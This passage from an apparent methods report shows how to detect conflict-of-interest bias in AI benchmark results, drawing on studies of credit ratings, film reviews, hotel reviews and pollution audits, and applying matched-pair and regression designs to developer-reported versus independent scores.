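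The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The estimate fell to 0.25 notches when Fitch, the third-largest agency, replaced S&P. S&P was not a perfectly neutral baseline, because Goldman Sachs briefly held a large stake in its parent company, McGraw-Hill. The 2015 paper reported that S&P favoured companies in Goldman's portfolio, though the published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), calls this evidence weak. The two agencies' ratings did not differ significantly for the 25 bonds related to both agencies' owners, as one would expect if both were inflated. Two AI evaluators with ties to the same developer could likewise agree because both inflate its scores.

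*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* tests the Berkshire tie with a different baseline, a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of unconnected companies, chosen so that its history matches that of the connected companies before the tie began. The estimated inflation reached nearly two notches by 2005 and then faded. This result supports the direction of Kedia and colleagues' finding but leaves its size very uncertain.

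Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares has "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". Its analysts might have been right to rate the related companies higher because they knew more about them. Kedia and colleagues found no sign of this. The higher ratings were not associated with a lower estimated risk of default, and the price of default insurance did not react more strongly when Moody's changed a related company's rating. They could not check the ratings against actual defaults because no related bond defaulted within two years of its issue.

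Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, applied the ownership design to ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Companies that shared a major shareholder with the rating agency tended to score higher, and their scores rose after a change in the agency's ownership created the link. Tang and colleagues also found that connected companies with high initial ratings often performed worse later, which is hard to explain if the agency rated them higher because it had better information about them. A similar check on AI safety ratings would compare them with the harm the rated products later caused.

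### When S&P began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P did so in 1974. For four years, therefore, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds while different customers paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as the baseline for S&P's. If higher numbers now stand for better ratings, the effect of the switch is

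(S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974).

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After the switch they rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

The weakness of this calculation is that S&P switched only once. If it had relaxed its standards in 1974 for some other reason, the estimated effect of the fees would include that change. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by checking which ratings rose. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, because it could expect higher fees from them or because their credit quality was lower. A general loosening should have raised other ratings too. The result for fees is more persuasive than the one for credit quality, because the safest bonds' ratings have little room to rise.

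Equal ratings after 1974 also do not show which level was correct. S&P could have been too strict while investors paid, or it could have used the new income for better research. Payment by investors does not guarantee neutrality either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high ratings on such bonds because regulators make them hold more capital against low-rated ones. Similarly, an AI leaderboard funded by businesses that have already bought a model would not necessarily be a neutral baseline.

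A more recent study examined what happened after Moody's and S&P each bought an agency that rates companies' ESG records. The purchases tied each agency to companies that were already paying its new parent for credit ratings. Li, Lou and Zhang compared these clients with non-clients before and after the purchases, measuring both groups' scores against a consensus of other ESG raters, according to Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*. A research brief from the Kellogg School of Management (2024) describes the result as evidence of inflated ratings. This design is stronger than that of the earlier S&P study because the non-clients' scores show how the ESG agency's standards changed for companies with no commercial tie.

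In AI, comparable changes in ownership and in who pays occurred when Meta bought its stake in Scale AI and when Arena introduced paid evaluations, respectively. If every major developer became an Arena customer at about the same time, there would be no comparison group without financial ties to Arena.

### Film critics and their parent companies

News Corp owned the film studio 20th Century Fox and newspapers such as the Wall Street Journal. Time Warner owned Warner Bros. and magazines such as Time. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) tested whether critics at these outlets favoured films from their parent company's studio. Critics at News Corp outlets rated Fox films higher than other studios' films.

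Favouritism could explain this gap, but so could taste, since critics at those outlets may like the kind of film Fox makes. To separate the two, DellaVigna and Hermle matched each studio's films with similar films from other studios, using individual film ratings as a record of people's preferences. If a critic likes a Fox comedy and a rival's comedy for the same audience equally, the high rating for the Fox film probably reflects taste. After matching, they found no evidence of bias at either company.

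This null result is informative, unlike the one from the cardiovascular trials, because the estimates are precise. DellaVigna and Hermle could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, on a four-star scale, in every 13 films, which averages less than 0.08 stars per review.

They also looked for favouritism that an average might hide. They tested individual outlets and journalists, and cases where a good review would have been worth more to the studio. To detect selective reporting, they checked whether outlets were more likely to review their own studio's films when those films were highly rated. They examined a review aggregation website that had its own conflict of interest. They found no systematic bias in any of these tests. In an early draft, however, DellaVigna and Alec Kennedy had concluded that reviewers were "mildly biased", according to Good Authority.

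DellaVigna and Hermle credit the result to competition and the outlets' need to protect their reputations. This may not carry over to AI, because buyers of AI models can't check a rating as easily as a filmgoer can check a review by watching the film.

Matching can also hide one kind of favouritism. Suppose an outlet hired critics because they enjoy the kind of film its parent company makes. Those critics would also praise the matched films from other studios, so analysts using the test would attribute their praise to taste. Similarly, analysts who compared a sponsor's AI model only with models that had the same strengths would miss a choice of tasks that favoured those strengths.

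### Hotel reviews on two websites

A hotel can post flattering reviews of itself and hostile reviews of its neighbours. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, measured this without identifying individual fake reviews. They compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and on Expedia, where only customers could post and faking a review therefore cost more.

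A simple difference between the sites would not be enough, because their users may have different tastes. The researchers therefore also compared hotels with different incentives to cheat. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from fake reviews, and a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains least. A chain's guests already know the brand, and an owner with many hotels has more to lose if someone exposes the fraud. For five-star reviews, the comparison is

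(TripAdvisor share − Expedia share, for hotels with a strong incentive) − (TripAdvisor share − Expedia share, for hotels with a weak incentive).

Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong incentive to fake reviews had a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia. Hotels near them had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than other hotels did.

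The result for five-star reviews assumes that, without cheating, the gap between the sites would be the same for independent and chain hotels. That could be false if travellers who love small independent hotels prefer to write on TripAdvisor. Travellers' choice of site is a less likely explanation for the result for neighbours, because a guest has little reason to choose a website based on who owns the hotel next door. The neighbour result also measures harm to rivals separately from self-promotion, which was not possible with the invented leaderboard of two models.

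The same approach could work for AI wherever one test is easier to manipulate than another. Researchers could compare an open vote, like TripAdvisor's reviews, with a vote limited to verified customers, like Expedia's. They could also compare a public benchmark with a holdout set of test items that the developer could not see beforehand. The difficulty is deciding which developers have the strongest incentive to cheat. A start-up seeking investment may gain more from a high rank than an established company, but it may also differ in the kind of model it builds.

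### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All four designs above depend on ties that companies formed for their own reasons. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the ties at random in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules required heavily polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The factories could shop for a lenient auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors probably measured nothing.

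The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
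- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and these auditors had reported 93% of factories as compliant. They had reported 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

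Results can cluster just inside a limit without any cheating, because factories may clean up only as much as the law requires, or regulators may set the limit where most factories can just meet it. The back-checks ruled out both explanations, because the true readings did not cluster. Researchers could look for a similar cluster in AI safety tests where a score above some threshold triggers restrictions, but they would need independent repeats of the tests to interpret it.

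The main comparison is again a difference-in-differences. Across all pollutants, the regression estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks | Falsely reported as compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%.

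Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, which paid more. But nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, using a fixed effect for each auditor, and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. On a stricter measure, the auditor's reading minus the back-check, the within-firm estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

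Factories also polluted less under the new system. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits per factory.

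The randomised experiment still had limitations. Roughly 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and reweighting the sample to represent them reduced the effect on false compliance from 23 to 19 points. The researchers chose the old-system factories for back-checking partly at random and partly to include auditors who worked under both systems. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

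Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform as a package, since the sample was too small to test each part separately. This is the most important limit for anyone copying the reform. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks do little if factories can keep hiring lenient auditors, and random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of honest work.

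Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator collect AI developers' fees and pick the evaluators, which resembles the first two parts. The Gujarat results support pooled payment and outside assignment when combined with independent checks, but provide little evidence of how well they would work alone. The checks would be easier in AI in one respect, because an evaluator can rerun the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available, whereas emissions change from day to day.

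The table lists the data that each design would need in order to test AI evaluators.

| Design | Comparison in AI | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner ties (Kedia and colleagues) | Models from developers that share an investor with an evaluator, scored by that evaluator and by an unconnected one | Investors' stakes in evaluators and developers, with dates; both evaluators' scores for the same models, some from before the tie |
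| Change in who pays (Jiang and colleagues) | An evaluator's scores before and after it starts charging developers, measured against another evaluator's | The date each developer became a customer and what it paid; scores from both periods; some developers that never became customers |
| Affiliated reviewers (DellaVigna and Hermle) | An affiliated developer's models and similar models from other developers | Individual votes or task-by-task scores for matching models; a list of models the evaluator chose not to test |
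| Two platforms (Mayzlin and colleagues) | The same models on a test that is easy to manipulate and on one that is hard to manipulate | Scores from both tests; a measure of each developer's incentive to cheat, fixed before looking at the scores |
| Random assignment (Duflo and colleagues) | Evaluators assigned at random and paid from a pool, against evaluators that developers choose and pay | Developers willing to take part; fixed model versions; independent reruns of a random share of tests in both groups |

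## Do developers report higher scores than independent testers find?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks, and outsiders later run some of the same tests. Each benchmark run by both gives a matched pair of scores for the same model, one from the developer and one from an outsider. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effects of the model's quality and the test's difficulty, just as subtracting S&P's rating from Moody's removed the effect of the bond's quality.

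For pair i, let F(i) be the first-party score, which the developer reports, and O(i) the outsider's. The gap is

d(i) = F(i) − O(i),

and the test averages the gaps over all n pairs. With s as the standard deviation of the gaps, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

average gap ± t × s ÷ √n,

where t is about 2 for large samples and 2.45 for seven pairs. If the whole interval lies above zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the developers' higher scores. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so an analyst should allow for similarities between pairs from the same developer, as Kedia and colleagues did for bonds from the same issuer.

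One pair proves little, because each score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For a model that gets 85% on a 198-question test, that is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points if their errors are independent. Two honest testers would then differ by more than 5 points about one time in six.

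This calculation overstates the noise when both parties use the same questions. Much of the 2.5 points comes from chance in which questions are on the test, which both parties share. The rest arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. This variation can be very large on short tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and varied most on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions.

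### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on it with scores from its own runs, using the best-performing model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
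| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each gap by the gap's standard error and found no significant difference for any model. It concluded that most reports align closely with its results and that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and the most common answer counts.

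Pooling the eight gaps is a more sensitive way to find a small bias that many developers share than testing each gap separately. Mistral did not report a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps average 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.1. Developers' scores were therefore slightly higher on average, even though no single gap was significant. With Mistral included, the average falls to 0.7 and the interval becomes −0.7 to 2.0, so the pooled result is significant only when that doubtful pair is excluded.

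The seven gaps also vary much less than one would expect from Epoch's standard errors of 2 to 3 points. This would happen if most of the error came from the choice of questions, because Epoch and the developers used the same questions.

Individual gaps can be much larger than the 1-point average. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but says testers often don't disclose theirs, which makes the exact cause hard to find. Epoch is also an imperfect baseline because several of these developers are its customers. If those ties raised Epoch's scores, the gaps in the table would be too small.

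### SPAR's 194 matched pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (SPAR, 2026) found a much larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than third parties' (confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026) describes the work as his research for SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, an AI safety fellowship programme. His main aim was to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and he found no significant difference in how much the two countries' developers over-reported.

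Donahue drew on three databases, as SPAR's *How We Built This* explains. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 third-party scores and LLM Stats supplied 2,315 developer-reported scores. Epoch AI's database added 176 external scores and 177 from developers. A language model grouped the different names the databases use for the same model or benchmark, and re-examined doubtful matches three times. Further checks tested whether the two scores in each pair came from the same model version, benchmark version and test set-up.

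Fewer than 8% of the sources' 2,492 first-party scores, counting any duplicates, ended up in a verified pair. Most of the others had no match because only one source had measured the benchmark.

The surviving pairs may still include mismatches. If the 194 pairs are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point in Epoch's seven. Sampling error alone is unlikely to produce such a wide spread, except on very short tests. Differences in set-up are a more likely cause, since a language model had to judge whether set-ups matched when the sources gave too little detail. SPAR's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models when choosing model variants, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary thresholds for outliers.

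SPAR also gives an example that conflicts with its headline average gap of 5.0 points. It describes a 0.2-point gap, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, as typical of the average bias. A gap that small could be typical of individual pairs if a minority of very large gaps raised the average, and SPAR does describe the distribution as skewed in that direction. The median gap, and the average among only the best-matched pairs, would therefore be more informative than the overall average.

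### Disagreements without a direction

A third estimate counts disagreements of any kind. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public results from 30 organisations and looked for cases where more than one of them had reported the same model on the same metric. They flagged a group of scores if

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (range of the scale) > 0.05.

On a scale from 0 to 100%, this means a difference of more than 5 points. They flagged 94 of 181 groups, or 52%.

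This figure measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores, regardless of who reported them, so it is not evidence that developers exaggerate. The paper doesn't break the 94 groups down by who reported the higher score. One of its largest disagreements is between two third parties. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for a Llama 3.2 model on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. In another, the developer's score may be the lower one. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% at LLM Stats, which mostly collects developers' own figures, to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis.

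The threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the low end of what Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Two honest testers who each ran the test once would get scores more than 5 points apart about 48% of the time. Chance explains much less of the difference on a long test such as MMLU-Pro. But some scores on long tests may differ because Reuel and colleagues' software matched results from different tests. When they checked a sample of its benchmark matches by hand, only 77% were correct.

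### Innocent reasons for a gap

Two parties can run "the same" benchmark quite differently. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared format for evaluation results, notes that different testing software produces different scores for nominally identical tests. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that they word the instructions differently and use three different default temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words.)

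The table shows the size of some of these effects, as measured by Epoch AI, Hochlehnert and colleagues, and the developer MiniMax. A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. An API is the connection through which a tester sends questions to a model.

| What differed | Model and test | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant |
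| Temperature | Nine small models on three mathematics tests | Up to 15 points |
| Computer hardware | OpenRS-1.5B on a 30-question mathematics test | Up to 8 points |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| API | A MiniMax model on tau-bench, a test of agents | 23 points |

Reasoning effort, meaning how much computing a model uses before it answers, can also create a gap. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it reported over 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, using what its research chief called "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes this figure as probably an upper bound. The number of attempts matters too, because a model allowed several tries at each problem will solve more of them than one allowed a single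 try.

The developer's score may also change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed five metrics in the announcement of its Astra model within hours of publishing it. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. A dataset of matched pairs should therefore record when each score was collected and which version of the model it describes.

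These causes widen the gap more often than they narrow it, because an outsider's mistakes usually lower the model's score, which makes the developer look as if it exaggerated. When Epoch AI tested companies that host open models, some of them returned errors or cut answers short. One connection failed to pass on the requested reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can process). The average gap could therefore be above zero even if every developer reported honestly.

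Embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and comparison, had a similar problem. Some of them need a particular word or phrase, called a prefix, before each text. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) reports that when MTEB, the main leaderboard for these models, began replacing developers' reported scores with verified ones, the BGE family of models did much worse than reported. The scores matched once the leaderboard's maintainers added support for the right prefixes.

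### Separating the set-up from the score

An outsider can isolate these differences by running the test twice, once with the developer's set-up and once with a standard one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor do this and publish both numbers. If R is the outsider's score with the developer's set-up, the gap splits into two parts:

F − O = (F − R) + (R − O).

Suppose a developer reports 80%, and an outsider gets 78% with the developer's set-up and 71% with a standard one. The difference in set-up accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap, and the outsider could not reproduce the other 2. Repeated runs would show whether those 2 points are more than chance.

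When nobody can rerun the tests, a regression can make a rougher adjustment:

d(i) = δ + θ·Z(i) + ε(i).

Z(i) records how the developer's settings in pair i differ from the outsider's, for example in reasoning effort or the number of attempts. The coefficients θ estimate how much these differences affect the score gap, and δ is the average gap that would remain if the settings were the same. This works only if both parties disclose their settings, and developers rarely do.

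The adjustment raises a question of interpretation similar to the one about weak comparators in drug trials. If customers can use the developer's set-up, the 7 points may be real ability that the standard test misses. But if the developer picked the set-up because it gave the highest score and did not disclose it, readers will expect performance they may not get and will misjudge rivals whose scores come from a standard set-up. In that case, the choice of set-up is a source of sponsorship bias, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the test is meant to find. An analyst should therefore report the gap with and without the adjustment. The adjusted gap measures misreporting, while the unadjusted gap measures how much a reader relying on the developer's score would overrate the model.

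### Choosing a favourable prompt

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested for this kind of choice without a second party's score. They used language models to write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks, ran six embedding models with every prompt, and checked where the scores reported on MTEB fell in the resulting ranges. If developers had picked prompts without regard to the results, about half of the reported scores should lie above the median (middle) score.

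Most models' reported scores lay above it. The choice of prompt could also change the ranking. For example, bge-large rose from fifth to third with its best prompts while the other models kept their defaults. A party that controlled all the prompts could put any of the six models first by giving that model its best prompts and the others their worst.

A matched-pair test could completely miss bias from prompt selection. MTEB lets submitters specify a model's prompts, so the leaderboard's verified score would match the developer's even if the developer had picked the best of 40 prompts. The F − R part of the gap would be zero, and the inflation would appear only when compared with scores from other prompts.

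The finding also has an innocent explanation. If a developer trains a model with a certain prompt and tells customers to use it, the model's good performance with that prompt is real. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer can report whichever prompt worked best during development without intending to mislead anyone. Some reported scores were too low, because the BGE models did worse with their default prompts than with most others on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of tweets. The study tested only six models, all of them small and three from the BGE family, and only in English.

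### Inflation that matched pairs cannot reveal

Subtracting one score from the other also removes any error they share. If a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, the developer and the outsider will both get a score that is too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states that this popular test is increasingly contaminated in this way. A gap of zero on this test would mean only that the outsider had reproduced the developer's score.

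A developer can also report accurate scores on the tests that suit its model best. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond result. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of benchmarks, some of which are not public, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them for their results. The US government has its own interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but that would not explain why its GPQA result matched DeepSeek's.

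LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* looks for this wider kind of exaggeration without requiring both parties to use the same benchmark. For each of 49 models, it combines self-reported coding scores into one measure, and verified benchmarks, community results and users' votes into another. The two measures correlate at 0.79. LLM Stats then fits a line through the models and treats those whose claims lie above it as over-claiming. However, the line passes through the middle of the data, so some models will lie above it even if every developer is honest. If every developer inflated its scores by 5 points, the line would move up and no model would look worse. The method can therefore rank developers by how much they claim relative to one another, but cannot measure how much they exaggerate overall.

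### Comparing tied and untied third parties

All of these comparisons concern developers' reports about their own models. They do not test whether an outside evaluator favours a developer it has ties to. That takes a second comparison, a difference-in-differences between two third parties. Let V(m) be model m's score from an evaluator with ties to some developers, and U(m) its score on the same benchmark from an evaluator with no ties to any of them. The tie effect is

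τ = average of [V(m) − U(m)] over tied developers' models − average of [V(m) − U(m)] over other developers' models.

The invented scores below show how this differs from the test of self-reporting. Model A's developer funds the tied evaluator, and Model B's developer has no ties.

| | Developer's own score | Tied evaluator | Untied evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 81 | 75 |
| Model B | 74 | 71 | 69 |

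A's developer reports a score 1 point above the tied evaluator's, and B's developer reports one 3 points above, so A's developer looks more honest. Compared with the untied evaluator's scores, the gaps are 7 points for A and 5 for B, which makes B's developer look more honest. The tied evaluator scores A 6 points higher than the untied one does but B only 2 points higher, so the estimated effect of the tie is 6 − 2 = 4 points.

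The subtraction removes set-up differences that affect all models equally. For example, CAISI says its prompts, scaffold and token limits probably lower its SWE-bench Verified scores. The subtraction does not remove the advantage of a scaffold that suits one developer's models, which would look the same as favouritism.

Epoch's and SPAR's comparisons can't provide this estimate as they stand because they use third-party scores as a neutral baseline. But Epoch has paying customers, and so does Artificial Analysis, the source of most of SPAR's third-party scores. Reusing these data would require a record of which developers had paid each evaluator, and when.

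## Do benchmarks favour the developers connected to them?

A developer may pay for a test that suits its own models. To detect this bias, an analyst has to compare benchmarks and check whether the developer's models do better on the tests it has ties to than their scores on other tests would predict. A matched pair of scores will not reveal the bias, because an outsider who runs the test will get the same high score.

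### The regression and a worked example

The regression for this has the same form as the one for evaluators, with a benchmark b in place of the evaluator and β in place of τ:

y(m,b) = α(m) + γ(b) + β·T(m,b) + ε(m,b).

As before, α(m) is the model's ability, and T(m,b) is 1 if a tie exists and 0 if not. The constant γ(b) reflects the benchmark's difficulty and is higher for easier benchmarks. The tie effect β is in percentage points. The error ε(m,b) contains chance variation and anything particular to this model on this benchmark that the other terms leave out.

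The invented grid below has three models from different developers. Model A's developer funded Benchmark 1, and there are no other ties.

| | Benchmark 1 (maths, tied to A's developer) | Benchmark 2 (maths) | Benchmark 3 (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 52 |
| Model B | 58 | 52 | 52 |
| Model C | 50 | 44 | 48 |
| A's lead over the average of B and C | 16 | 12 | 2 |

To find β by hand, first work out what Model A should have scored on Benchmark 1 without the tie. Models B and C average 54 on Benchmark 1 and 49 on the other two, so Benchmark 1 is 5 points easier. Model A averages 56 on the other two, so it should have scored 56 + 5 = 61. It scored 70, and β is therefore 9. The last row of the table gives the same answer as a difference-in-differences, because A's lead is 16 points on the tied benchmark and averages 7 on the untied ones:

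16 − (12 + 2) ÷ 2 = 9.

Real tables of benchmark scores have missing cells and several tied developers, so a computer has to fit all the constants at once, but the logic is the same. A tied benchmark helps to estimate β only if some of the models on it come from developers with no tie to it, since otherwise the effect can't be separated from the benchmark's difficulty constant. A tied developer's models help only if they also have scores on benchmarks the developer has no tie to.

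To allow for the ceiling on percentage scores, analysts can replace the straight-line formula with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = s(b) × [α(m) − D(b) + β·T(m,b)].

Here p is the expected share of correct answers, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty and s(b) is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. On this curve, an advantage that lifts one model from 50% to 60% would lift another from 90% to only 93%. Epoch AI fits such curves for its Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale of general ability. The index has terms for ability, difficulty and slope, so an analyst would only have to add a term for the tie.

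### Developers' models have different strengths

The 9 points in the example are probably not all bias. Model A leads by 12 points on the untied maths test (Benchmark 2) and by only 2 on the coding test (Benchmark 3), so it seems to be especially good at maths. The estimated tie effect is 16 − 12 = 4 points when compared with Benchmark 2 alone, and 16 − 2 = 14 points when compared with Benchmark 3 alone.

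A developer's priorities are the hardest confounder to deal with, because they can explain both why its models are strong in an area and why it is connected to a benchmark in that area. A company training its models to do mathematics needs hard problems to measure its progress, so it may fund a maths benchmark on which its models would have led anyway.

Epoch AI has measured how far developers' models differ in this way. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation among models. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the most similar cases. The largest component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, so Epoch treats it as general ability.

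The next component was much smaller. It gave high weight to tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch describes this component as only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

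OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and an analyst using the component could overestimate or underestimate any bias in OpenAI's favour. An analyst whose regression has only one ability constant for each model might find that OpenAI's models do unusually well on FrontierMath and attribute this to the funding, when the cause is that they are good at maths. But FrontierMath is also one of the benchmarks that define the component, so if OpenAI's access had inflated its models' scores there, an analyst who used the component would mistake some of the inflation for mathematical ability. The analyst should therefore estimate each model's strengths without the benchmark tied to the developer.

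Epoch's newer indexes for single skills make this easier. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates the models' ability using only the benchmarks in one field, such as maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes that users can also choose their own set of benchmarks. A maths index without FrontierMath would predict each model's score on FrontierMath, and β would be estimated by how far the tied developer's models exceed their predicted scores, compared with its rivals' models.

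Recent figures suggest how much the confounder can distort results. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The gap therefore shifted by 5 points in Anthropic's favour on the software index. If Anthropic had funded a new software benchmark, an analyst who controlled only for general ability could have mistaken this shift for favouritism.

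Strengths also change quickly. Epoch found that Claude's long-standing weakness in maths had nearly disappeared by the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models, whose maths scores were within a point of their general ones. A single constant for "Anthropic's skill at maths" would be wrong for either the older models or the newer ones. Each model needs its own constant for each skill s, which changes the regression to

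y(m,b) = α(m,s) + γ(b) + β·T(m,b) + ε(m,b).

The new constant plays the same role as Oostrom's constant for each drug within each pair. With it, β comes only from comparisons between tied and untied benchmarks of the same skill, such as Benchmarks 1 and 2 in the example. If a developer has ties to every benchmark of some skill, its models' scores on that skill contribute nothing to the estimate of β.

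### What a test of the same skill cannot remove

Comparing only benchmarks that test the same skill removes just a little of the ordinary variation in how benchmarks rank models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones (1 would mean identical rankings). A model can therefore do unusually well on one benchmark in a category for reasons unrelated to its developer's ties to that benchmark.

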